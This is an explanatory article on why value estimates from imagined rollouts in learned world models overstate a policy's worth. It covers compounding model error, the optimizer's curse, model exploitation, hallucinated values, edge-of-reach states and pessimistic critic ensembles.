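# Optimistic value estimates from long imagined rollouts, and errors that model ensembles share

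## What does it mean to value a policy inside a learned model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The simplest methods do all their trial and error in the environment, which takes many trials and can break hardware if the agent is a robot. Model-based methods fit a *world model*, a network that predicts what follows an action, and do much of the training or testing on its predictions instead. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which joined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop.

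The score an agent earns in such practice is a prediction, and how far to trust it depends on where its parts come from.

A two-legged robot has to learn to walk in a physics simulator. The simulator stands in for reality, since the robot is ultimately judged by its performance there. The world model is a neural network fitted to recordings from the simulator, and it can be wrong wherever the recordings are sparse. At each step the robot is in some *state* (its joint angles and their speeds, and the height and tilt of its torso). It takes an *action*, a set of motor torques, and receives a *reward*, say 1 for every step on which it is upright and moving forward, and 0 from the moment it falls. Its *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. Here "world model" has the narrow sense usual in reinforcement learning, a learned function from state and action to next state, together with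 a predictor of the reward. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) include this definition in *World Models*, though some writers now use the term for almost any general-purpose simulator.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards counting less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a reward now. The *value* of a state is the expected return from it under a given policy. If a robot earns a reward of 1 per step, its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 if it will walk forever and 39.5 if it will fall after 50 steps. Reward and value can easily differ. A robot that throws itself forward still earns 1 for that step, but its value is low because it is about to hit the floor. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing the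 two first in a list of practical pitfalls.

### The H-step estimate

Nobody can add up predicted rewards for ever. The usual procedure runs the policy in the model for a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* $H$, and feeds each predicted state back in as the starting point for the next prediction. Such a chain, with no real observations in between, is an *imagined rollout*. A second network, the *critic*, then supplies an estimate of everything that would come afterwards:

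$$\hat V_H(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r_t \;+\; \gamma^H\, v(\hat s_H)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state where the rollout starts, $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $\hat s_H$ is the last imagined state, and $v(\hat s_H)$ is the critic's output for that state. The world model predicts the rewards in the sum, and the critic computes the last term from a state that the world model produced.

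The weight $\gamma^H$ determines how much of the estimate comes from the critic. For the robot that walks forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and both networks exactly right, the 100 points divide as follows.

| Horizon | Weight of the critic's final estimate | Points from predicted rewards | Points from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.951 | 4.9 | 95.1 |
| 15 | 0.860 | 14.0 | 86.0 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 39.5 | 60.5 |
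| 500 | 0.007 | 99.3 | 0.7 |

For the robot that falls after 50 steps, a 15-step rollout ends long before the fall, so even a perfect world model contributes only 14 points, and the critic has to account for the rest. If the critic outputs 100, as it would for a robot that keeps walking, the estimate is 100 when the true value is 39.5. This is *overestimation*, which means that a predicted reward, return or value is higher than what the same policy or actions obtain in the real environment. A 500-step rollout hardly depends on the critic, but the world model has to predict the fall 50 steps into its own predictions. If it misses the fall and predicts steady walking, the estimate is again about 100. Longer rollouts therefore reduce the effect of the critic's errors but increase the effect of the world model's. This may not improve the estimate, because *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical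 AI* (2026) notes that errors can accumulate along a rollout.

### One training cycle

The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer family, which began with *Dream to Control* (2019). *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, Dreamer 3. Applied to the walking robot, Dreamer 3 trains in a repeating cycle.

The robot first acts in the simulator. A policy network, the *actor*, picks each action without look-ahead, and the agent stores the sensor readings, actions and rewards in a replay buffer. The agent then trains the world model on sequences from that buffer. An encoder compresses each reading into a short code, and a recurrent network keeps a summary of what has happened so far. The model learns to predict the next code from this summary, without access to the next reading. It also learns to predict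 the reward and whether the episode continues. If a fall ends the episode, the continuation output effectively predicts falls.

The imagined rollouts start from stored experience, as they have since *Dream to Control*, so the first state at least encodes something that really happened. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next code, reward and continuation flag, and the two alternate until the horizon. The model need not produce images along the way. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the paper on the second Dreamer, reports that this allows 2,500 trajectories to run in parallel on a single graphics processor.

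Finally, the critic and the actor learn from the imagined data. The critic adjusts its prediction for each imagined state towards an estimate of the return. The actor raises the probability of actions whose estimated return exceeds the critic's prediction and lowers it for the others. The robot then goes back to the simulator with its new policy. In practice these stages overlap, and all the networks train while the robot collects data.

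The critic's target includes the critic's own output at a later state. This is *bootstrapping*, and it lets an error at one state pass into the targets for earlier states. As a precaution, Hafner and colleagues keep the critic close to a slow-moving average of its own past versions. They also train it, at a lower weight (0.3 against 1), on replayed trajectories, where the rewards are real. And they start the output weights of the critic and the reward predictor at zero, because random starting weights could produce large predicted rewards that delay learning. The actor cannot alter the world model, but it can drift towards behaviour that scores well only because the model's predictions about it are wrong. An improvement that exists in the model but not in the simulator is called *model exploitation*.

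The rollouts are short. For Dreamer 3, Hafner and colleagues give a prediction horizon of 16 and a discount factor of 0.997. The preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), also gives 16 in its text but lists an imagination horizon of 15 in its table of settings, which fits 16 states joined by 15 steps. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the newest version. The paper keeps the discount factor at 0.997 but gives no imagination horizon (the 192 frames it mentions are the model's memory of the past), so Dreamer 3's figure is the latest available.

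At a discount factor of 0.997 rewards matter over roughly 333 steps, more than twenty times the length of the rollout, and the critic's final estimate in the H-step formula would have a weight of 0.96. Dreamer in fact trains on a variant, the $\lambda$-return, which blends estimates of every length from one step up to the full horizon:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

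where $c_t$ is the continuation flag. At $\lambda = 1$ the blend collapses into the H-step formula. Dreamer 3 uses $\lambda = 0.95$. Working the weights through for 15 steps without a fall gives about 0.44 to the critic's last estimate and 0.53 to its estimates at earlier imagined states. So the blend does not reduce the reliance on the critic. It spreads it along the rollout.

### Where the data come from, and what the model predicts

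Dreamer 3 learns *online*, so the results of its mistakes enter its training data. If the model predicts that a stumbling gait works, the robot tries it and falls, and the fall goes into the buffer for the next round of fitting. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed, so the model's mistakes aren't corrected this way. Dreamer 4 learned to play the video game Minecraft offline, from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its rollouts start from moments in the recordings, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a copy that only imitates the players.

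In 1,000 hour-long episodes of the actual game, imagination training raised the rate at which Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%, and the rate for diamonds from zero to 0.7%. Half of the training mixture consisted of sequences in which a player accomplished one of the tasks, and Hafner and colleagues excluded those sequences when fitting the dynamics "to avoid optimistic generations".

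The rollouts so far have all been *closed-loop*, meaning that the policy reacts to each predicted state. In an *open-loop* rollout, the model receives a fixed list of actions in advance. Hafner and colleagues show one in which Dreamer 3 gets five frames of an unseen video of a four-legged robot, plus the full list of actions, and predicts the next 45 frames. This test is easy to score because the recording shows what those actions really did, but it is a weaker guide to the value of a policy. If the model predicts that the robot leans too far to the left, the actions in the list stay the same, whereas a policy would correct for a lean that does not exist, and the imagined trajectory would diverge from the real one in a new way.

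A human can take the place of the policy in a closed-loop test. When a player tried 16 Minecraft tasks inside learned models of the game, they could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. Building tasks failed in Oasis because large structures that the player had never built appeared after a few blocks.

Models also differ in what they predict. A *state-based* model of the walking robot predicts measured quantities such as the knee angle, so its errors have units such as degrees. A *latent* model predicts a compressed representation, typically learned from camera images, whose coordinates have no units. Dreamer 3 uses a latent representation even when its input is joint readings. The choice often depends on what the agent can observe. Zidan and colleagues point out that when the agent observes everything relevant, the model's state may coincide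 with the true one. Otherwise the model has to infer a state from the history, and two inferred states can be close together even when the robot's true states are not.

### Ensembles and their disagreement

A single model's prediction usually comes with no reliable indication of how wrong it may be. A common remedy is to train several models, an *ensemble*, and compare their predictions. In the basic version, the members share an architecture and training data, but each starts from different random weights and trains on the data in a different order. (Some versions also give each member its own random resample of the data.) Training pulls the members towards the same predictions where the data are dense, but only weakly where they are sparse, so predictions there can still differ because of the random starting weights.

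*Disagreement* is the spread of the members' predictions for the same input. With $K$ members $f_1, \dots, f_K$, a usual measure is the standard deviation around their mean $\bar f$:

$$d(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\rVert^2}$$

Suppose five ensemble members predict that the robot's knee will be at 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 degrees after the next step. Their mean is 30 and their disagreement, measured as the standard deviation, is 0.63. In an unfamiliar posture they might predict 12, 25, 30, 38 and 45 degrees. The mean is still 30, but the disagreement is 11.3, and an agent has good reason to discount whatever the model predicts from there. For a full state with many joints, one first scales each quantity by its typical range so that the fastest-changing ones don't dominate the measure.

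The formula does not include the true knee angle. If the true angle in the first case is 40 degrees, the members are off by about ten degrees, but their disagreement is still 0.63. An error that all members make in the same direction is a *shared bias*, and their disagreement does not show it.

### What an imagined value is for

Dreamer uses imagined values to train a policy. An agent can also use them to choose a single action. It tries many candidate action sequences in the model, scores each with the H-step estimate, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and starts again at the next step. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this planning at each step with training a policy network entirely in imagination.

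The remaining use is *policy selection*, the choice of which finished policy to deploy. Engineers with ten saved versions of the walking policy might run each of them in the model and keep the one with the highest predicted value. Their *regret* is the real value of the best available policy minus the real value of the one they chose. A model can put the robot's feet a centimetre out of place throughout and still give the right values. It can also add 20 points to every policy's value, and regret will still be zero because the order is unchanged. But suppose it correctly values a steady walker, the best policy available, at 90, and gives 100 to the policy that falls after 50 steps because it fails to predict the fall. The engineers then deploy the policy that falls, whose real value is 39.5, and their regret is 50.5.

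## How can a longer imagined rollout come to overstate a policy's value?

The model's largest mistake favoured the policy that falls, so the engineers deployed that policy. The mistake could just as well have gone the other way, since a model that predicts falls that never happen would undervalue a steady walker. Fitting a network to recorded transitions doesn't in itself favour either kind of mistake. So we need to explain both how large the error in a long rollout can get and why it so often overstates the policy's value.

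### How errors grow along a rollout

In a deterministic environment, let $f$ be the true transition function and $\hat f$ the learned one. Suppose that, from a correct state, the model predicts the next state with an error of at most $e$. This bounds the error after the first step of the rollout, but every later step starts from a state that is already wrong, so the model carries the old error forward and adds a new one.

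How much of the old error it passes on depends on the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If $L = 1.1$, two states that are 1 cm apart lead to next states at most 1.1 cm apart. Writing $\delta_k$ for the error after $k$ steps,

$$\delta_{k+1} \;\le\; \lVert \hat f(\hat s_k) - \hat f(s_k)\rVert + \lVert \hat f(s_k) - f(s_k)\rVert \;\le\; L\,\delta_k + e$$

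The rollout starts from a real state, so $\delta_0 = 0$, and repeating the step gives

$$\delta_k \;\le\; e\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} L^i$$

Here is the bound for $e = 0.01$, on a scale where 1 is the typical range of the state.

| $L$ | Largest error after 15 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | 11.6 |

With $L = 0.9$, old errors fade, and the total stays below 0.1 however long the rollout is. A heavily damped joint behaves roughly like this. An upright robot that starts to tip behaves more like the last row, because a small difference in lean soon becomes a large one. A bound of 11.6 is more than eleven times the range of the state, so it no longer limits the error.

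*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves the same bound for environments with randomness. It shows that $L$ can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real environment's, and that the bound is tight when the model is deterministic and linear. For instance, if the real state grows by 10% at each step and the model predicts the same growth plus 0.01, the error after 50 steps is about 11.6, equal to the bound.

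Their theorem assumes a fixed list of actions, so it applies to open-loop rollouts. In a closed-loop rollout, the policy reacts to the model's incorrect state, and the relevant constant is the one for the whole step from state to action to next state. A policy that corrects each deviation can bring this constant below 1, while one that switches abruptly between actions can push it well above 1. Song, Wang and Li (2026) apply the bound to latent world models in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*. They note that rollouts in these models can also drift towards familiar codes, and warn that the accumulated error can bias the H-step value estimate.

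### From wrong states to wrong values

A wrong state affects the return only if it changes the predicted reward. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that if $L = 1$ and there is no discounting, the return error from wrong states can grow with the square of the horizon, while the error from the reward predictor's own mistakes grows only in proportion to the horizon. Suppose each step adds 0.01 to the state error, and a state error of 0.01 shifts the predicted reward by up to 0.01. State errors can then change the return by up to 1.05 over 15 steps and 12.25 over 50. A reward predictor that is off by 0.01 at every step adds at most 0.15 over 15 steps and 0.50 over 50.

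The classic result of this kind is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. It compares the value of one policy in two environments, here the real one and the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The predicted reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$, and the predicted probabilities of the next states differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total, so that the model puts at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability in the wrong place. Then

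$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the coefficient on transition error is quadratic in this horizon, which makes transition error more serious than reward error. A reward error of 0.01 can shift the value by 1 point out of a possible 100, but a transition error of 0.01 can shift it by 49.5.

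That second figure is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at each step, even when it has already misplaced all there is. At $\epsilon_T = 0.05$ the lemma allows an error of 247.5 points in a value that cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two environments still have in common, which is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ after $t$ steps, and arrive at

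$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

When $\epsilon_R = 0$, the bound is 33.1 points at a transition error of 0.01 and 71.2 points at 0.05. No smaller bound is possible, because a constructed pair of environments reaches this one.

Their construction applies to the walking robot. Suppose the real robot has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step and the model never predicts a fall. The true value is 66.9 and the model's estimate is 100. If instead the real robot never falls and the model predicts a 0.5% chance of falling at each step, the true value is 100 and the estimate is 66.9. The transition error and the bound are the same in both cases. All of these bounds limit the absolute size of the error, and none implies that overestimation is more likely than underestimation.

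A small bias can become a large one over a long rollout. Without discounting, the model that never predicts a fall overestimates the return by 0.5 points over 15 steps and by 5.7 points over 50.

Whether errors add up in this way depends on how they are related. If a reward predictor's errors are independent from step to step, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the predictor is always 0.1 too high, the errors don't cancel, and their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps.

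| Steps (no discounting) | Independent errors: typical size of the sum | Constant bias of 0.1: size of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 5 |
| 500 | 2.24 | 50 |

Real reward predictors probably lie somewhere in between. Successive states in a rollout are similar, so a network that overestimates the reward in one state is likely to overestimate it in the next.

### Picking the highest estimate

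Picking the option with the highest estimated value tends to produce an overestimate, even when each estimate's error averages zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. That option usually comes out best partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high, so on average it turns out to be worth less than estimated.

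Suppose ten saved versions of the walking policy are all truly worth 100, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the version with the highest estimate appears to be worth about 115. With a hundred versions, the highest error averages 2.51 standard deviations, and the highest estimate is about 125. Choosing that version doesn't reduce real performance, since all the versions are equally good, but it leads the engineers to expect a higher value than they will get.

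The effect shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then tends to win on merit. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give figures for three options. With errors of the same size as before, three equally good policies lead to an overestimate of 8.5 points. If their true values are 10 points apart, the overestimate is 5.4 points and the best policy wins 73% of the time. At 30 points apart it is 0.7 points, and the best policy wins 98% of the time. (The original paper had put the middle figure at 2.2 points because of a mistake in the simulation, so the curse is more persistent than it first appeared.)

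The winner's extra inflation is also smaller when the policies share errors, because shared errors don't affect which one wins. When the errors have a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 15 points to about 8. Ten versions of one policy, run in the same world model, probably visit many of the same states, so their errors should be far from independent.

Longer rollouts spread the value estimates more widely, so choosing the policy with the highest estimate leads to a larger overestimate even when the errors are unbiased. If the independent reward errors in the table are also independent across policies, the winner among ten equally good policies is overestimated by about 0.6 points after 15 steps, 1.1 after 50 and 3.4 after 500.

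### Searching for the model's mistakes

Training a policy inside the model is a much stronger form of selection than picking the best of ten finished policies, because each update changes the policy to raise the predicted return, whether the increase comes from better walking or from a mistake in the model.

The simulation lemma assumes a small error at every state and action, but fitting a model to data makes the error small only on average over the data. The survey's second version of the lemma allows for this by adding a term for how much the policy under evaluation differs from the policy that collected the data, and training in imagination increases that difference.

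Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) observed this result in simulated robots in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*. They repeatedly collected data, fitted a neural network to the transitions, and trained a policy on the network's predictions until the predicted return stopped improving. The algorithm used the true reward function and no critic, so any gap between predicted and real return had to come from the predicted states. With a single model on Swimmer, a snake-like robot rewarded for forward speed over 200 steps, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell.

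Kurutach and colleagues explain that training leads the policy towards states where data are scarce and the model's predictions can be "erroneous to the policy's advantage". Ordinary precautions against overfitting don't solve the problem. The team tried stopping training early based on the policy's score from held-out starting states, but the same model still computed that score and made the same mistakes from the new states.

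A longer horizon gives the policy more steps to reach a state where the model overestimates reward, and to collect the reward it wrongly predicts. Suppose the reward is forward speed, and normal walking earns 1 per step. The model's one flaw is that it predicts a speed of 3 in a deep crouch, a posture absent from the data, when the real robot would not move. Getting into the crouch takes 20 steps, during which the robot earns nothing.

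| Horizon (no discounting, no critic) | Predicted return of walking | Predicted return of crouching | Real return of crouching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 0 |

The flaw does no harm below 30 steps, because walking has the higher predicted return. Beyond 30 steps, a policy that maximises predicted return will crouch. Only the rollout length differs between rows, since the model is the same in each. Shorter rollouts would help here, though they also put more weight on the critic.

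This is *model exploitation*, which *RENEW* (2026) calls the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better in reality and the other is better in the model. A model can meet this definition without overestimating any policy's value, because underestimating the better policy can also reverse the ranking.

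The paper proves that exploitability is practically unavoidable when the set of policies is large. If an agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously, then every model either ranks all policies in the order of their real values, assigns them all the same value, or puts some pair in the wrong order. Real value and predicted value are both smooth functions of the policy's parameters, so where their directions of steepest increase differ, some small change to the policy raises the predicted value and lowers the real one.

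The result guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it or that the loss will be large. The paper therefore also defines a relaxed version of exploitability and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a safe horizon within which a model is not exploitable in this relaxed sense.

Direct measurements of the gap between predicted and received return are mixed. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares planners that search a learned model for good action sequences over 10, 20 or 30 steps. A purely gradient-based planner made the most optimistic predictions at 20 and 30 steps, as one would expect if following the model's gradient finds its mistakes efficiently. But a version that combined the gradient method with random sampling was not clearly more optimistic than the planners that only sampled. The results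 for 10 steps also pool a different set of world models from those for 20 and 30, so they are poor evidence of how optimism changes with horizon.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little model exploitation when it compared predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright. The differences were small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and to replanning at every step, which gives the agent a chance to correct for a wrong prediction before acting on the next one. The test covered only one task, but it shows that training or planning in an imperfect model need not produce a large overestimate.

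### Bootstrapping from states that do not exist

The H-step estimate ends with the critic's value for the last imagined state. In a long rollout, that may be a state the robot can never reach, such as one with a foot below the floor. The critic still outputs a value, but no real experience has ever corrected it, so it depends on the critic's starting weights and on how the critic generalises from other states.

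Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) call such numbers hallucinated values in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. The term also covers the values of reachable states that are too rare for those values to have had much training. The paper's *Hallucinated Value Hypothesis* is that an agent learns a worse policy when it updates the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones.

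A longer rollout is more likely to end in an invented state, but discounting also gives the critic's final estimate less weight. Suppose that each step has a 0.5% chance of moving the rollout permanently into invented states, that the critic overrates those states by 30 points, and that $\gamma = 0.99$. The expected overestimate is then 1.9 points for a 15-step rollout and 4.0 points for 50 steps. It peaks at about 4.4 points around 80 steps and falls to 0.2 points at 500 steps, where the critic's estimate has almost no weight.

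Aminmansour and colleagues tested the hypothesis with Dyna agents, which update their values on both real and simulated transitions. These agents learn *action values*, $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The standard update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the highest-valued action in the next state. Using the highest value reintroduces selection at every update, because the highest of several untrained action values is likely to be too high.

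Their main test, BorderWorld, is a 42 × 42 grid. The agent moves north, east, south or west and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre. The grid is surrounded by border cells that the agent can never enter. The researchers gave the agents a model that was perfect except for one deliberate error: it predicted that a move towards the border would lead into it. They also set all values to 1 at the start. Because of discounting, a cell far from the goal is worth less than 1, so the border cells started with values that were too high, and the agent could never correct them by visiting those cells.

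The agents differed in whether they used a forward or backward model and whether they made one-step or multi-step updates. A forward model predicts the next state, and a backward model predicts which state could have come before. A one-step update bootstraps from the neighbouring state in the trajectory, and a multi-step update adds up the rewards along the trajectory and bootstraps from its end. Another one-step backward agent used rollouts of only a single imagined step.

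| Model and update | Real states bootstrap from imagined ones? | Outcome in BorderWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | Yes | Improves a little, then stalls |
| Forward, multi-step | Yes | Improves a little, then stalls |
| Backward, one-step | Yes, after two or more imagined steps | Improves a little, then stalls |
| Backward, one-step, single imagined step | No | Learns to reach the goal |
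| Backward, multi-step | No | Learns to reach the goal |

The results are averages over 30 runs of 250,000 steps each. After 100,000 steps, the three failing agents assigned high values to the real cells next to the border, although the only reward was in the centre. When one of these agents came near the edge, it moved towards the wall instead of the goal.

The agents fail in slightly different ways. The forward one-step agent raises the value of an edge cell towards that of the imagined border cell beyond it. It also updates the border cells, so their values slowly come down, but in the meantime the agent has learned to walk into walls. The forward multi-step agent updates only the real state where the rollout started, and hardly ever corrects the border cells. The backward one-step agent can imagine a border cell as its previous state and the edge cell as the state before that. It then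 updates the edge cell by bootstrapping from the border cell's value.

A backward multi-step rollout always ends in a real state, because the agent starts from a state it has visited and imagines what could have led there. It then updates the values of the imagined states towards the value of the real one. If it imagines a border cell, that cell's value moves towards a sensible number, and the wrong value doesn't spread to the rest of the grid.

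BorderWorld shows that the mechanism can ruin learning, but the researchers built the flaw and the high starting values into it. So they also tested the agents on three standard tasks, using models learned from 100,000 recorded transitions and random starting weights for the values. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the three agents that had failed in BorderWorld did worse than Q-learning, which uses the same update rule without simulated experience. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, only the forward multi-step agent did worse than Q-learning. The backward multi-step agent beat Q-learning on all three tasks.

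The evidence from these tasks is weaker than that from BorderWorld. Two of the agents that should suffer from hallucinated values still gained from planning on Cartpole. The backward agent limited to a single imagined step should avoid this problem, yet it did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, probably because rewards spread too slowly from state to state. The choice of model and update therefore affects learning in other ways too, and hallucinated values can't explain every difference.

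Hallucinated values can also be too low, and online learning helps less with those because the agent avoids the states concerned and never gets the data that would correct the model there. When Aminmansour and colleagues let the agents update their models every 32 steps, the forward agents generally gained more than the backward ones, but the broad pattern of failures remained. In offline learning, even the values that are too high go uncorrected, and those attract the policy.

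Dreamer 3 also bootstraps from imagined states, although training its critic partly on replayed experience should reduce the risk. A backward model avoids the problem altogether but has its own drawbacks. Several states can lead to the same one, so the model may have no single correct predecessor to predict, and which predecessor is most likely depends on the policy the agent was following. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided this by collecting the initial training data for their models under a fixed policy, which an agent that is still learning cannot do.

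## Do shorter rollouts remove the overestimation?

The simplest defence against these errors is to stop the rollout early. The crouching robot needed at least 30 steps to exploit its model's flaw, and a short rollout has less time to drift into states that do not exist. Most model-based agents use short rollouts for this reason. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual horizon at 1 to 20 steps.

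An early stop leaves more of the estimate to the critic, whose error may be the larger of the two. Let $r_t$ and $s_t$ be the rewards and states that the policy would really meet, and $V$ its real value. The error of the H-step estimate then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\hat V_H(s_0) - V(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t(\hat r_t - r_t) \;+\; \gamma^H\big(v(\hat s_H) - V(s_H)\big)$$

The sum is how much the model overestimates the rewards, and the last term is how much the critic overestimates what comes afterwards. In a random environment, the equation holds on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 5-step rollout, a critic that is 30 points too high makes the estimate 28.5 points too high, even when the world model is perfect. Short rollouts therefore help only if the critic is reliable where they end, and in offline learning, short rollouts can make the critic unreliable.

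### States at the edge of reach

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined a family of offline methods that fit an ensemble of world models to the fixed dataset, run short rollouts from recorded states, and train the actor and critic on the individual transitions. Most of these methods also subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the ensemble members disagree.

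Each update changes the critic's value at the state where a transition starts and bootstraps from its value at the state where the transition ends. So training corrects the critic's value at a state only if some transition in the training data starts there.

For example, a wheeled robot might move at most 1 metre per step along a track, with a dataset that covers positions from 0 to 10 metres and rollouts that last five steps. The robot can reach 14.5 metres only on the fifth step, where the rollout stops, so that position can appear in the training data as a next state but never as a state from which the robot tries an action. Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner. A rollout can also end at 12.5 metres, but other rollouts pass through that position and continue, so training does correct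 the critic's value there.

Suppose there are no rewards nearby and the critic starts with a value of 20 at 14.5 metres, where the true value is 0. The update at 13.5 metres moves the value towards 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, and the update at 12.5 metres moves it towards 19.6. By 9.5 metres, inside the dataset, the target is 19.0. The actor then favours actions that lead to the edge, and more rollouts end there.

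The error can grow as well as spread. A neural network that raises its output at 13.5 metres will usually raise it at 14.5 metres too, a drift that Ni and colleagues attribute to shared parameters. The next round of updates then copies the higher value inwards. If the network always sets the value at the edge 5% above its neighbour's, each round multiplies the values by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, and they reach ten billion times their original size after just under 600 rounds.

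Sims and colleagues saw values this large when they trained an agent without a penalty on data from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The critic's values passed $10^{10}$. The model's rewards were too small to explain this. They averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true rewards, and on two other datasets they were slightly lower than the true ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards below 10 per step can add up to a value of at most 1,000, and a value of $10^{10}$ would need rewards of about $10^8$ per step.

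Even with accurate rewards, model error could still have an effect, because the critic could be overrating unreal states generated by the model. The team therefore replaced the learned model with the true simulator and kept the rest of the procedure. The true simulator generates no unreal states. It also removes ensemble disagreement, so the penalties fall to zero and all the penalised methods become the same algorithm.

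The table gives scores on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, scaled so that an expert policy scores 100. The first number in each cell is for MOBILE, a leading penalised method, with its learned model. The second is for MOBILE with the true dynamics. The columns are for data from a half-trained policy, data from that policy's training history, and a mixture of half-trained and expert data.

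| Robot | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

Switching to an error-free model made the policy much worse on Walker2d and on two of the three Hopper datasets, so those collapses are hard to explain by model error. On HalfCheetah the change was small in two of three cases, so the paper's statement that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for that robot.

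The researchers tested the cause directly on a toy problem. A point moves around a plane, the agent knows the true dynamics, and rollouts last 10 steps although real episodes last 30. The policy improved for about 25 epochs, then started to move toward state-action pairs it had never tried. After about 160 epochs it began to reach edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of the reward. When the researchers replaced the critic's values with the correct ones only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled, the agent learned the task.

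These edge-of-reach states differ from the border cells in BorderWorld, which the agent could never enter. They can be real and easy to visit, but the agent never acts in them because the rollout ends there.

The result also changes the explanation of why disagreement penalties work. Their designers meant them to counter model error, but disagreement tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties mostly work by accident. They report a correlation of 0.27 to 0.49, depending on the dataset, between one such penalty and the spread among several critics, so the two overlap only partly.

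### Taking the lowest of several critics

Their remedy, *Reach-Aware Value Learning* or RAVL, drops the penalty on the model and makes the critic pessimistic instead. The agent trains $N$ critics, usually ten, and each of them learns from the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s', \pi(s'))$$

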